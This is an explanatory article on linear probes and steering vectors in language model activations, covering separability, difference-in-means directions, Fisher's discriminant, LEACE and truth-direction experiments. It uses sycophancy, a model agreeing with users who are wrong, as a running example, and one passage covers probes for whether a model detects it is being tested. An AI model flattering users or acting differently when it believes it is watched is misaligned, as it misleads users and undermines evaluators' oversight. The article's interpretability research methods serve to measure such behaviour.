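# Linear separability of beliefs and stances in language model activations, and what it means for steering

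## Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To make each prediction, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers study to learn things that the output alone does not show. One of the simplest things to look for is linear separability, which means that a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to tell two kinds of case apart. Steering means trying to change the model's behaviour by changing the numbers.

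*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses a subtraction problem to illustrate sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users too much. When asked for 18 − 12 with no hint of what the user thinks, the model answers 6. But it agrees both with a user who says the answer is 5 and with a user who says it is 6. Only the agreement with 5 contradicts the model's neutral answer. The paper calls agreement with the wrong claim sycophantic and agreement with the right one genuine. Its main experiments keep only questions that the model gets right under a neutral prompt, because otherwise a model that could not subtract would look like one that defers to the user.

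The filter also provides a working definition of "belief". A model's belief is whatever its neutral answers or activations indicate it treats as true, whether or not models believe things the way people do. Its stance is the position it takes towards a claim, a user or an issue, such as agreeing, deferring or leaning left. In the first conversation, the model's stance differs from its belief.

This pair of answers, like any similar pair, raises three questions. Can a linear classifier tell the two kinds of agreement apart from the model's internal numbers? Do those numbers form clusters, meaning groups tight enough for an algorithm to find without labels? (Linear separability does not require clusters.) Does adding one fixed vector to those numbers change one kind of agreement without changing the other?

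### Layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Every layer then does two things to it. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

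h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

Each step also rescales its input first, which the formulas leave out.

The running vector h is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and "writes" to it by adding to it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. An activation, also called a hidden state, is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

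A direction in the residual stream, which is a fixed pattern of weights across all the entries, is a better candidate for carrying meaning than a single entry. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any one entry to mean something by itself. Layers communicate by adding vectors to the stream, and an experimenter can add a vector in the same way to steer the model.

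Researchers must choose which token and layer to record activations from, because a distinction that is easy to find at one token and layer may be missing at another. Vennemeyer and colleagues record the activation at the token that ends the sentence, where attention can have gathered information from all the earlier tokens. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, record it at the answer token.

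### Linear probes

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed using linear probes to look inside image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The comparison fits because the probes are trained separately and do not affect the network they measure.

For the two agreements, the procedure would go like this. Run the model on several hundred conversations, record one activation h from each, and label each conversation as sycophantic or genuine. The probe has one weight for every entry of h, collected in a vector w, plus a constant b. It computes the score

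s = w · h + b

which means: multiply each entry by its weight, add everything up, add b. A sigmoid function squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. Statisticians call this logistic regression. The probe then puts every activation with a score above some threshold in one class and the rest in the other. The boundary between the classes is flat (a line if activations had two entries, a plane if they had three). If such a boundary divides the classes, they are linearly separable. In practice researchers use the term when a probe makes few errors on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in its training.

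Held-out data are essential because activations often have more entries than the dataset has examples. When they do, a flat boundary can almost always fit any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect score on the training data doesn't show that the activations encode the labelled property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further checks, such as training the same probe on random labels or on the activations of a randomised model, to see how much of its accuracy remains.

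Keeping the probe linear is another precaution. A sufficiently powerful classifier could do the subtraction itself and label 18 − 12 = 5 as false, even if the model's activations did not encode this.

Even a simple probe with good held-out accuracy can detect a property other than the intended one. If a sycophancy probe is trained only on conversations where the model agrees with the user, the sycophantic examples are exactly those where the user is wrong. The probe could then succeed by detecting false claims rather than deference. The dataset also needs conversations in which the user is wrong and the model disagrees.

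The usual measure of how well such scores separate two classes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose two sycophantic answers score 9 and 4.5 and two genuine ones score 6 and 1.5. The sycophantic answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, all except 4.5 against 6, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. AUROC needs no threshold, but it depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be 1 whether the gap between the classes is wide or tiny.

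### The difference-in-means direction

There is a way to get a direction without training anything. Average the activations of one class, average those of the other, and subtract:

v = (mean of positive activations) − (mean of negative activations)

In a made-up example where activations have two entries, the sycophantic answers give (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1), and the genuine ones give (1, 2) and (1, 0), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives v = (3, 0). When v is used as a probe, a new activation's score is its dot product with v, so (2, 5) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 6.

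*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a thought experiment to show why the difference in means can be preferable to logistic regression. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not perpendicular. The unrelated feature varies independently of whether a statement is true. Logistic regression finds the boundary with the widest margin, so it tilts its weights to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. This gives a good classifier, but the weights no longer point along the truth direction. The difference in means does, because variation unrelated to truth averages out. For better classification on data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark restore the tilt by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the activation entries vary together). The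 best direction for classifying examples can therefore differ from the direction along which the model represents the feature, even in an idealised case with no noise.

The averaging helps only if the unrelated feature is balanced across the two classes. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a collection in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe for French trained on this collection can pick up some information about gender. A difference in means would too, because v includes anything that differs on average between the classes.

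### Activation addition

To steer a model with v, the experimenter picks a layer, lets the model run up to that point, and replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered activation, and the model's weights don't change. The vector v is now a steering vector, and the number α sets its strength. Positive values of α push the model towards the behaviour, and negative values push it away. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) is one of the early papers on this technique, which is known as activation addition.

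Braun and colleagues build their vectors from matched pairs. For an honesty vector, a pair might consist of the same question, whether the sky is often blue, answered once with "Yes" and once with "No". They record the activation at each answer, subtract one from the other, and average the differences over many questions. Because the examples are paired, this gives the same vector as subtracting one class mean from the other.

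In the toy example, adding v with α = 0.5 turns (2, 5) into (3.5, 5), and the score along v goes from 6 to 10.5. Adding αv always raises that score by α times the squared length of v, in any model, so evidence about the model has to come from its output rather than from the change in the probe's score after steering.

The values of α in different papers are also hard to compare. Braun and colleagues mostly add the raw mean difference once (α = 1), which shifts every activation by the full distance between the class means. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores methods separately on detecting concepts and on steering, first rescales the vector to length 1, so α is the distance moved. Both approaches shift the activations by the same amount for every input, including inputs whose activations were already well on the desired side.

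### The linear representation hypothesis

Probes and steering vectors both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts can be read along directions in activation space and that moving an activation along those directions changes what the model does. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call the first claim "representation formation" and the second "representation use", and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

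Their version is stricter. For formation, there must be weights and a constant that predict the feature from the activation with an average error below a stated tolerance. For use, a stated intervention on the activation must produce the corresponding change in the output. Both claims must name the model, layer, feature and data. This precision matters because the looser claim, that models represent *some* features linearly, is almost impossible to refute. A defender can respond to any nonlinear feature by saying it was never one of the "some".

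The reading claim can be true even when the claim about use is false. Belinkov explains that the probe and the model are trained separately, so the probe's accuracy carries no information about whether the model relies on what the probe found. In the toy activations, the first entry separates the classes perfectly, so a probe can read the class from it. Suppose that every later layer gives this entry a weight of zero and uses only the second. Then, ignoring the rescaling step, adding any multiple of (3, 0) leaves the output unchanged.

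*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) adds a mathematical reason for caution about using a probe as a steering vector. A steering vector is a displacement, while a probe is a rule for turning activations into scores. Computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length, but they behave differently under a change of units. When metres are converted to centimetres, a displacement of 1 becomes 100, while a slope of 1 degree per metre becomes 0.01 degrees per centimetre. Converting a probe into a steering vector requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and Park and colleagues show that training a language model does not single one out. They construct an inner product under which the probe and the steering vector coincide. As Lee and colleagues point out, that result covers only the final layer, just before the model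 picks its next token, while much of the probing literature concerns intermediate layers.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Roughly, a model might build its activations by adding up one direction per feature, but pack in so many features that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can't recover each of them, although a non-linear decoder could. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

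### Two senses of behavioural entanglement

Park and colleagues count a steering vector as representing a concept only if adding it changes that concept and no others. Behaviours that are hard to separate this cleanly are often called entangled, but the word is used for two different situations.

In one sense of "entangled", two behaviours look alike in the output. The two agreements about 18 − 12 are entangled in this sense because each reply repeats the user's figure, and a reader who saw only the word "yes" could not tell them apart. The model's activations may still differ sharply between the two.

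In the other, two behaviours change together when an experimenter means to change only one. For example, a vector meant to reduce sycophantic agreement might also reduce genuine agreement, so the model would contradict users who are right. Behaviours can be entangled in this way without resembling each other, as would happen if steering against flattery also made a model worse at arithmetic. Behaviours that look identical in the output may also be easy to steer separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues stress that finding two behaviours along different directions does not prove they can be steered separately, because the model might not use those directions independently when it produces its answer.

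Researchers measure this second kind of entanglement in more than one way. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of the side effects of steering, takes the root mean square of the changes in behaviours that were not the target. Squaring discards the sign, so an accidental improvement counts as much as accidental damage, and the benchmark reports the harmful share separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a selectivity ratio, which divides the change in the targeted behaviour by the largest change in any other. If sycophantic agreement rises by 20 percentage points and genuine agreement falls by 5, with nothing else changing more, selectivity is 4. Changes of 8 and 2 points would give the same ratio, so they also report the sizes of the changes.

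## How classes can be separable without forming clusters

When activations have thousands of entries, two classes can be almost perfectly separable by a linear probe and still form no clusters. For example, suppose a model's activations have 4,096 entries and come in two classes, sycophantic and genuine agreement. Every entry varies randomly around its class average with a standard deviation of 1. The two class averages differ by 6 in the first entry and are the same in all the others.

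### Six units in 4,096 dimensions

A probe that uses only the first entry, with its threshold halfway between the class means, is right 99.9% of the time because the threshold is three standard deviations from each mean. The discriminability index, d′, measures this separation as the distance between the class means along a line, divided by the typical spread within a class. Here it is 6 / 1 = 6.

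Now suppose someone without the labels looks for the classes by checking which activations lie close together. Two activations from the same class differ a little in every entry, and the square of that difference averages 2. Adding up all the entries and taking the square root gives the typical distances:

same class: √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5

different classes: √(2 × 4,096 + 6²) ≈ 90.7

Mixed pairs are on average only 0.2 farther apart than same-class pairs, while individual distances vary by about 1 in either direction. A randomly chosen mixed pair is therefore farther apart than a randomly chosen same-class pair only about 56% of the time, so grouping activations by distance fails. Distance counts every entry equally, so the difference in the one entry that separates the classes is lost in the noise from the other 4,095. The probe gives those 4,095 entries a weight of zero.

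Principal component analysis (PCA) does better here. It finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. The first entry has a variance of 10 (1 from noise and 9 because the class averages lie 3 units either side of the middle), and every other entry has a variance of 1. With 500 activations, the leading component would have a cosine of about 0.69 with the label axis, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

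But PCA succeeds only because the label is the largest source of variation, and real text also varies in topic and wording. If ten other directions, each with a variance of 100, represent that variation, they become the first ten components and the label comes eleventh. Researchers usually plot only the first two components, where the two classes would overlap even though the probe would still be right 99.9% of the time.

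### Plots of real activations

Marks and Tegmark built sets of simple statements that varied in little except their truth. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the first two principal components of the activations at each statement's final punctuation separated true statements from false ones. At the last word, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word instead, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. In the smallest model, number comparisons grouped by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

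A two-dimensional plot can also hide linear separability when the classes do form clusters. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) studied how OLMo-2 models represent eight tasks, such as giving an adjective's antonym or its comparative form. The researchers generated 200 rephrasings of an instruction and recorded the activation at its last token. In a two-dimensional plot, the tasks formed what they call well-defined clusters, but straight lines could not divide them. But a linear probe on the full activations identified the task with over 98% accuracy on test examples.

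The two plotted dimensions had even been chosen using the labels. The method, linear discriminant analysis, picks the directions that best separate known classes, but eight classes can need up to seven such directions and a flat plot can show only two. The probe result may also partly reflect vocabulary, since rephrasings of one instruction probably share distinctive words.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also tested how the model uses these activations by copying them into a run that lacked the instruction. Copying activations from two layers at once raised the rank of the correct answer by more than the sum of the two layers' separate effects. So representations that a linear probe can separate may still combine non-linearly, and intervening at a single layer can understate their effect.

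Another plotting method, t-SNE, arranges points on a page so that near neighbours stay near. Earlier researchers had found separate task clusters with it. But t-SNE uses the distances between points, so in the made-up case it would have only a weak signal. A plot that mixes two classes is therefore poor evidence that a probe could not separate them.

Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, looked for clusters in image models by searching for density peaks, which are regions where many activations lie close together. In ResNet152, a deep image classifier, the activations at layer 34 formed a single peak. By layer 97 there were two, one for animals and one for objects, and peaks for individual classes appeared only around layer 140. Alain and Bengio's probes improved steadily with depth in the image classifiers they measured. The networks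 differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a class can become easier for a probe to identify well before it has its own peak. Doimo also examined Image GPT, which is closer to a language model in that it learns to generate images without labels. Its peaks did not correspond to the image categories, although in the middle layers an image's nearest neighbours tended to belong to the same category as the image.

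### Estimating the mean difference from examples

So far the class averages were known exactly. In practice an experimenter has to estimate them. Return to the simple case with noise of 1 in every direction, and take 250 unrelated examples of each class. The average of 250 examples has a variance of 1/250 = 0.004 in each entry, and subtracting one average from the other doubles that to 0.008. This is tiny for a single entry, but there are 4,096 of them:

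squared length of the true difference: 6² = 36

squared length of the noise: 4,096 × 0.008 ≈ 32.8

The estimated vector is about 8.3 units long, and its cosine with the true axis is 6 / 8.3 ≈ 0.72. About 48% of its squared length is noise.

This has little effect on a probe. The probe multiplies the random part of its weights by the random part of each new activation, and most of the products cancel when added up. Its d′ falls from 6 to about 4.3, and its accuracy from 99.9% to about 98.5%.

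Steering has no such cancellation. Adding the vector moves every activation 6 units along the label axis and about 5.7 units in the same arbitrary direction. Later layers may or may not respond to this second shift.

Differences in topic and wording add noise to the estimate. The ten high-variance directions, if present, supply about a fifth of the total noise, even though there are 4,096 directions. If the sample happened to contain slightly more arithmetic in one class than in the other, the resulting vector would also steer towards arithmetic.

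Matched pairs reduce both problems. Suppose each pair uses the same question in the same words, once with a sycophantic answer and once with a genuine one. Anything that contributes equally to both activations disappears when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, write this as an equation. If an activation is a matrix A times a list of concept values, then the difference within a pair is

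δ = A_V × (change in the concepts that vary)

where A_V keeps only the columns of A for concepts that differ within pairs. In the made-up case, if the members of a pair share 90% of their variance in every direction, the noise in the estimate shrinks tenfold and the cosine rises from 0.72 to about 0.96.

Pairing can be very effective in real models. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to capture whether a model detects that it is being tested. Noël placed identical task text in two framings, one announcing an evaluation and one reading like ordinary use, and subtracted one framing's average activation from the other's. The direction computed from a single item had a cosine similarity of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In another researcher's dataset, where the items varied in surface form, the similarity was 0.138.

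However, an estimate can be stable and still capture the wrong thing. When Noël changed the wording of the two framings, the average cosine between the resulting directions was only 0.37. The experimenter's phrasing differs between the two prompts, so the subtraction doesn't remove its effect.

### Why the best probe points elsewhere

The entries of real activations vary together, so the best probe direction usually differs from the direction between the class means, even with unlimited data, as in Marks and Tegmark's thought experiment. The two directions are the same in the 4,096-dimensional case only because each entry's noise is independent of the others.

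Suppose activations have two entries and the class means differ by (2, 0). Within each class, each entry has a standard deviation of 2, and the entries have a correlation of 0.95. Along the mean difference, d′ is 2 / 2 = 1.0, and a threshold halfway between the means classifies about 69% of cases correctly.

The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it seems useless. But it tracks the noise in the first entry closely, and a probe can use it to subtract that noise:

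s = x₁ − 0.95 x₂

The class averages of this score still differ by 2, but its standard deviation is only about 0.62, so d′ rises to 3.2 and the accuracy to about 94.5%. The weights (1, −0.95) point 43.5 degrees away from the mean difference.

This score is the linear discriminant, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. In general its weights are

w = Σ⁻¹v

where Σ is the covariance matrix within a class. This is the correction that Marks and Tegmark apply to the mean difference v, and they prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited data and classes that share a covariance matrix.

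The two directions have different effects when used for steering. One way to set the strength, used by Marks and Tegmark, is to shift the average negative example until its probe score matches that of the average positive one. Along the discriminant, that takes a step of about (1.05, −1.00), whereas the difference between the class means is (2, 0). Both steps raise the probe's score by exactly 2, so the score can't distinguish them. But with the discriminant step, a later layer that reads only the first entry would get about half the intended change, and one that reads only the second would get a change unrelated to the class.

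*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a project from the summer of 2023, tested several methods of finding directions in Llama-2-7b-chat, using pairs of sentences in which one describes a more pleasant situation. Logistic regression classified the pairs best, with about 83% accuracy. But when the researchers added each method's direction to the activations and measured the sentiment of the text that followed, logistic regression did significantly worse than the other methods in later layers. Its direction also had a low cosine similarity with all the others.

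The researchers suspect that logistic regression picked up spurious correlations. But it would produce the same pattern without them if it had tilted its direction to cancel correlated noise, and their results fit both explanations. The direction between two K-means clusters, which can be found without labels, resembled most of the other directions. The researchers had prompted the model to consider how much happiness each scenario contained, which probably made the label a large source of variation.

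### When no linear probe can work

The mean difference also determines whether a linear probe can work. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that every class has the same average activation if and only if no linear predictor of the label achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss. Convex losses include the logistic loss that researchers usually train probes with. An equivalent condition is that every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

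One half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a class with the class's average score can never increase the expected loss. For a linear predictor, the average score of a class is the score of its average activation. If the classes have the same average activation, every example therefore gets the same score, and a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor. Conversely, if the average activations differ, adding a small weight along their difference to the constant guess lowers its logistic loss.

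A label can be fully present in the activations even when both classes have the same average. The standard example is XOR (exclusive or). Suppose one entry of the activation vector is +1 when a claim is true and −1 when it is false, and another is +1 when the user endorses the claim and −1 when they reject it. The user is right at (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and wrong at (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). If all four cases are equally common, both classes average (0, 0), and a linear probe trained to predict whether the user is right gives every case the same score. But the product of the two entries is +1 when the user is right and −1 when the user is wrong, so a non-linear classifier could read the label perfectly.

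The theorem does not cover accuracy, which is not a convex loss. In the XOR pattern, for example, a line that cuts off one corner classifies three of the four cases correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that some linear scores can also have an AUROC other than 0.5 when the class means are equal, although a probe trained to the optimum with logistic loss has an AUROC of 0.5 on its training data.

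He and colleagues describe another way for averages to hide a label, which would apply if deference were more common on some topics than on others. Suppose one entry of the activation takes these values:

| | Genuine agreement | Deferential agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0 | 1 |
| Geography | 2 | 3 |

Deferential answers score 1 higher than genuine ones on both topics, but both classes average 1.5 if three quarters of the deferential answers are about arithmetic and three quarters of the genuine ones are about geography. A linear probe trained on this entry alone then learns nothing from the mixture, although one trained on either topic separates the classes perfectly. In embeddings of face photographs from four vision models, He and colleagues equalised the class averages for one attribute and could still read it among photographs that shared a second attribute.

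*LEACE* introduces a method that equalises the class averages while changing the activations as little as possible. For two classes, it uses both directions from the previous example, measuring each activation with the linear discriminant and then subtracting the corresponding multiple of the mean difference. In the two-entry case, with values measured from the overall average, this removes the information that distinguished the classes by replacing the first entry with 0.95 times the second. The second entry doesn't change, so (3, 1) becomes (0.95, 1).

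The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the averages. In the Llama-2 experiment, linear probes trained on the data used for the removal fell to chance, but probes trained on separate data from the same source recovered some of the label.

### A worst-case argument for the mean difference

In a 2023 post for the research group EleutherAI, Belrose gave a theoretical reason to steer with the mean difference even when the discriminant predicts the label better. An experimenter does not know which weighted sum the model computes in later layers. The labels may also differ slightly from what the model represents. For instance, the experimenter may label statements as true or false while the model represents whether people commonly believe them.

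The argument assumes only that the model's own readout is linear and predicts the experimenter's labels better than a constant guess. Belrose calls such a readout admissible, and proves three things about it:

1. The weights of every admissible readout have a positive dot product with the mean difference.
2. Any weights with a positive dot product become admissible after suitable rescaling and a change of constant.
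3. Among all directions of a fixed length, the mean difference therefore has the best worst case.

Adding the mean difference pushes every admissible readout the right way, while adding any direction that isn't a positive multiple of it pushes at least one admissible readout the wrong way.

In the two-entry example, a later layer might compute such a readout, 0.7x₁ + x₂. Adding the mean difference (2, 0) raises its value by 1.4, but adding the discriminant step (1.05, −1.00) lowers it by about 0.26, even though that step produced the full intended change in the probe's output.

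This result guarantees only the sign of the change, not its size, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The guarantee does not apply if the model does not use the label or uses it non-linearly, as in the XOR pattern. It holds for the true mean difference, but the vector from 250 unpaired examples was almost half noise. It also covers only one readout, so the vector may have other effects.

### Perfect scores on random labels

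A linear probe can score perfectly on random labels if it has few enough training examples. Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s, by counting, how few that is. Take p examples in general position, meaning roughly that no coincidence lines them up, and a classifier with N adjustable weights. Out of the 2^p ways to split the examples into two classes, the number that a flat boundary can produce is

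C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If some boundary that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, a slight nudge puts the new point on either side, so that split gives rise to two. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Boundaries forced through a given point have one fewer adjustable weight, which leads to

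C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

and repeating this step produces the formula.

A line on a page has three weights, counting the constant. For four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible splits. If the points are the corners of a square, the two splits a line can't make are the XOR pattern and its reverse.

By the formula, every split is linearly separable when there are no more examples than weights. So a linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can fit any labels for 500 examples. The fraction of splits that are separable falls to one half when there are twice as many examples as weights, about 8,200 here. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls this limit of two random patterns per weight the natural capacity of such a classifier.

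Cover also showed that when there are no more training examples than weights, a perfect fit doesn't determine the class of a new example. Some boundaries that fit the training data put the new point in one class, and others put it in the other. A real probe can still do well on held-out data because real classes bunch together and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap, both of which Cover set aside.

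Even held-out accuracy needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of random directions. In the plain 4,096-dimensional case, a random direction flipped to point the right way would be correct only about 51.5% of the time. In the Llama-2 experiment, random directions reached around 60%, so the 83% for logistic regression is less impressive than it looks when compared with 50%.

Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed on new sentences only by recognising words and memorising their labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes control tasks as tasks with random labels, but if every example got its own random label, a probe's held-out accuracy would be at chance.

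They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with the task of identifying parts of speech:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (one hidden layer) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probes score about equally in the first column, but the second shows that the neural network could have achieved most of its score by memorising words. The linear probe's 71.2 in the second column is also far above chance, so linear probes memorise too. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the columns "selectivity", which is unrelated to the selectivity ratio for steering vectors.

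*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its label in the control task never changes, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A large gap between the two scores may therefore partly reflect differences between the tasks.

A difference-in-means direction has no training step in which to memorise anything, but it can still score well for the wrong reason. Noël adapted the control by randomly swapping the two sides of each pair before averaging, which destroys the direction's meaning and leaves everything else in place. For four models from one published study of test awareness, these meaningless directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. (The study had reported the best layer for each model, and picking the best of many layers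 inflates any score.)

Another problem with the test data was that the two classes differed in format. The "testing" prompts were mostly multiple-choice questions, and the "deployment" prompts were requests from real users. A simple classifier that counted words, without access to any language model, separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction that responds to prompt format will do well on held-out examples from such a set. Detecting such a direction requires examples in which format no longer predicts the label. Similar changes of context have also caused probes for truth to fail.

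## True and false statements, correct and incorrect answers

In 2023 researchers disagreed about whether language models have a "truth direction", along which the activations of true statements score higher than those of false ones. Several groups had trained probes that seemed to find one, but Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had shown that some of these probes failed on statements containing "not". The probes might have detected something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark tried to settle the question by testing LLaMA-2 models on simpler statements. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies still use the pair's datasets and methods.

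### Simple statements

Each of their main datasets follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word [word] means [English word]" or "x is larger than y". Other datasets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". The fixed wording leaves few accidental cues that a probe could use.

A model trained to predict text might represent how probable a statement is rather than whether it is true. Probability and truth have a correlation of 0.85 in the plain city statements, but negation can make false statements more probable than true ones. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. For negated Spanish translations, the correlation is −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements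 tend to be improbable, so the truth probes must use something besides probability.

To find where a model stores this information, they gave it the prompt "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago. Activations in three places affected the answer: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. The truth probes use activations from the end of the statement.

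In the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes transferred well between topics. Probes trained on number comparisons in both directions ("larger than" and "smaller than") classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, although the two datasets share almost no vocabulary. The difference in means did about as well as logistic regression in these two models, but worse in the 7-billion-parameter model.

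### Turning false statements into true ones

The two methods differed more when Marks and Tegmark used their directions for steering. They showed the model two labelled examples and then a new statement about a Spanish word, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. At the end of a false statement they added the truth direction, and at the end of a true one they subtracted it. If D is the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, the effect on false statements is

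effect = (D after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means that nothing changed. For false statements, an effect of 1 means that the model labels them TRUE as confidently as it does true statements. For true statements, it means that the model labels them FALSE as confidently as it does false statements.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
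|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
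| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on true and false statements all classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, steering with the difference in means had several times the effect of steering with logistic regression. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and logistic regression sometimes had the larger effect.

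Setting the strength by matching average probe scores favours the difference in means. Logistic regression's step is as long as the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is never longer than the difference-in-means step. In the previous section's two-entry example, the lengths are 1.45 for logistic regression and 2 for the difference in means. Part of logistic regression's weaker effect could therefore come from a shorter step rather than a worse direction.

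Two other results in the table show that how well a direction classifies statements doesn't always match how well it steers the model. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish words, but in the 13B model it cut the effect of the difference-in-means direction on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. The direction derived from likely and unlikely text classified truth poorly overall but had an effect of 0.70. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, which may explain some of this, but Marks and Tegmark leave both results open.

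### Why negation reverses some probes

A probe trained on plain statements can do worse than chance on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent both truth and another feature, such as whether the two things named in a statement are closely associated. Beijing and China are associated whether or not the statement contains "not". Suppose one entry of the activation represents truth and another represents association, with a strength of k:

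| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing is in China | +1 | +k |
| Beijing is in Peru | −1 | −k |
| Beijing is not in Peru | +1 | −k |
| Beijing is not in China | −1 | +k |

The difference in means is (2, 2k) for the plain statements and (2, −2k) for the negated ones. The cosine between these two directions is

(1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

With k = 3, the cosine between the two directions is −0.8, so a probe trained on plain statements ranks false negated statements above true ones. With k = 1, the directions are perpendicular, and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. With k = 1/3, the cosine is 0.8, and the probe transfers to negated statements. Training on both kinds of statement averages the two directions to (4, 0) / 2 = (2, 0), so association cancels out.

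The 13B model showed a similar sequence across its layers. The direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then perpendicular to it, and finally the same. Increasing model size had a similar effect. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13B model but the same in the 70B model.

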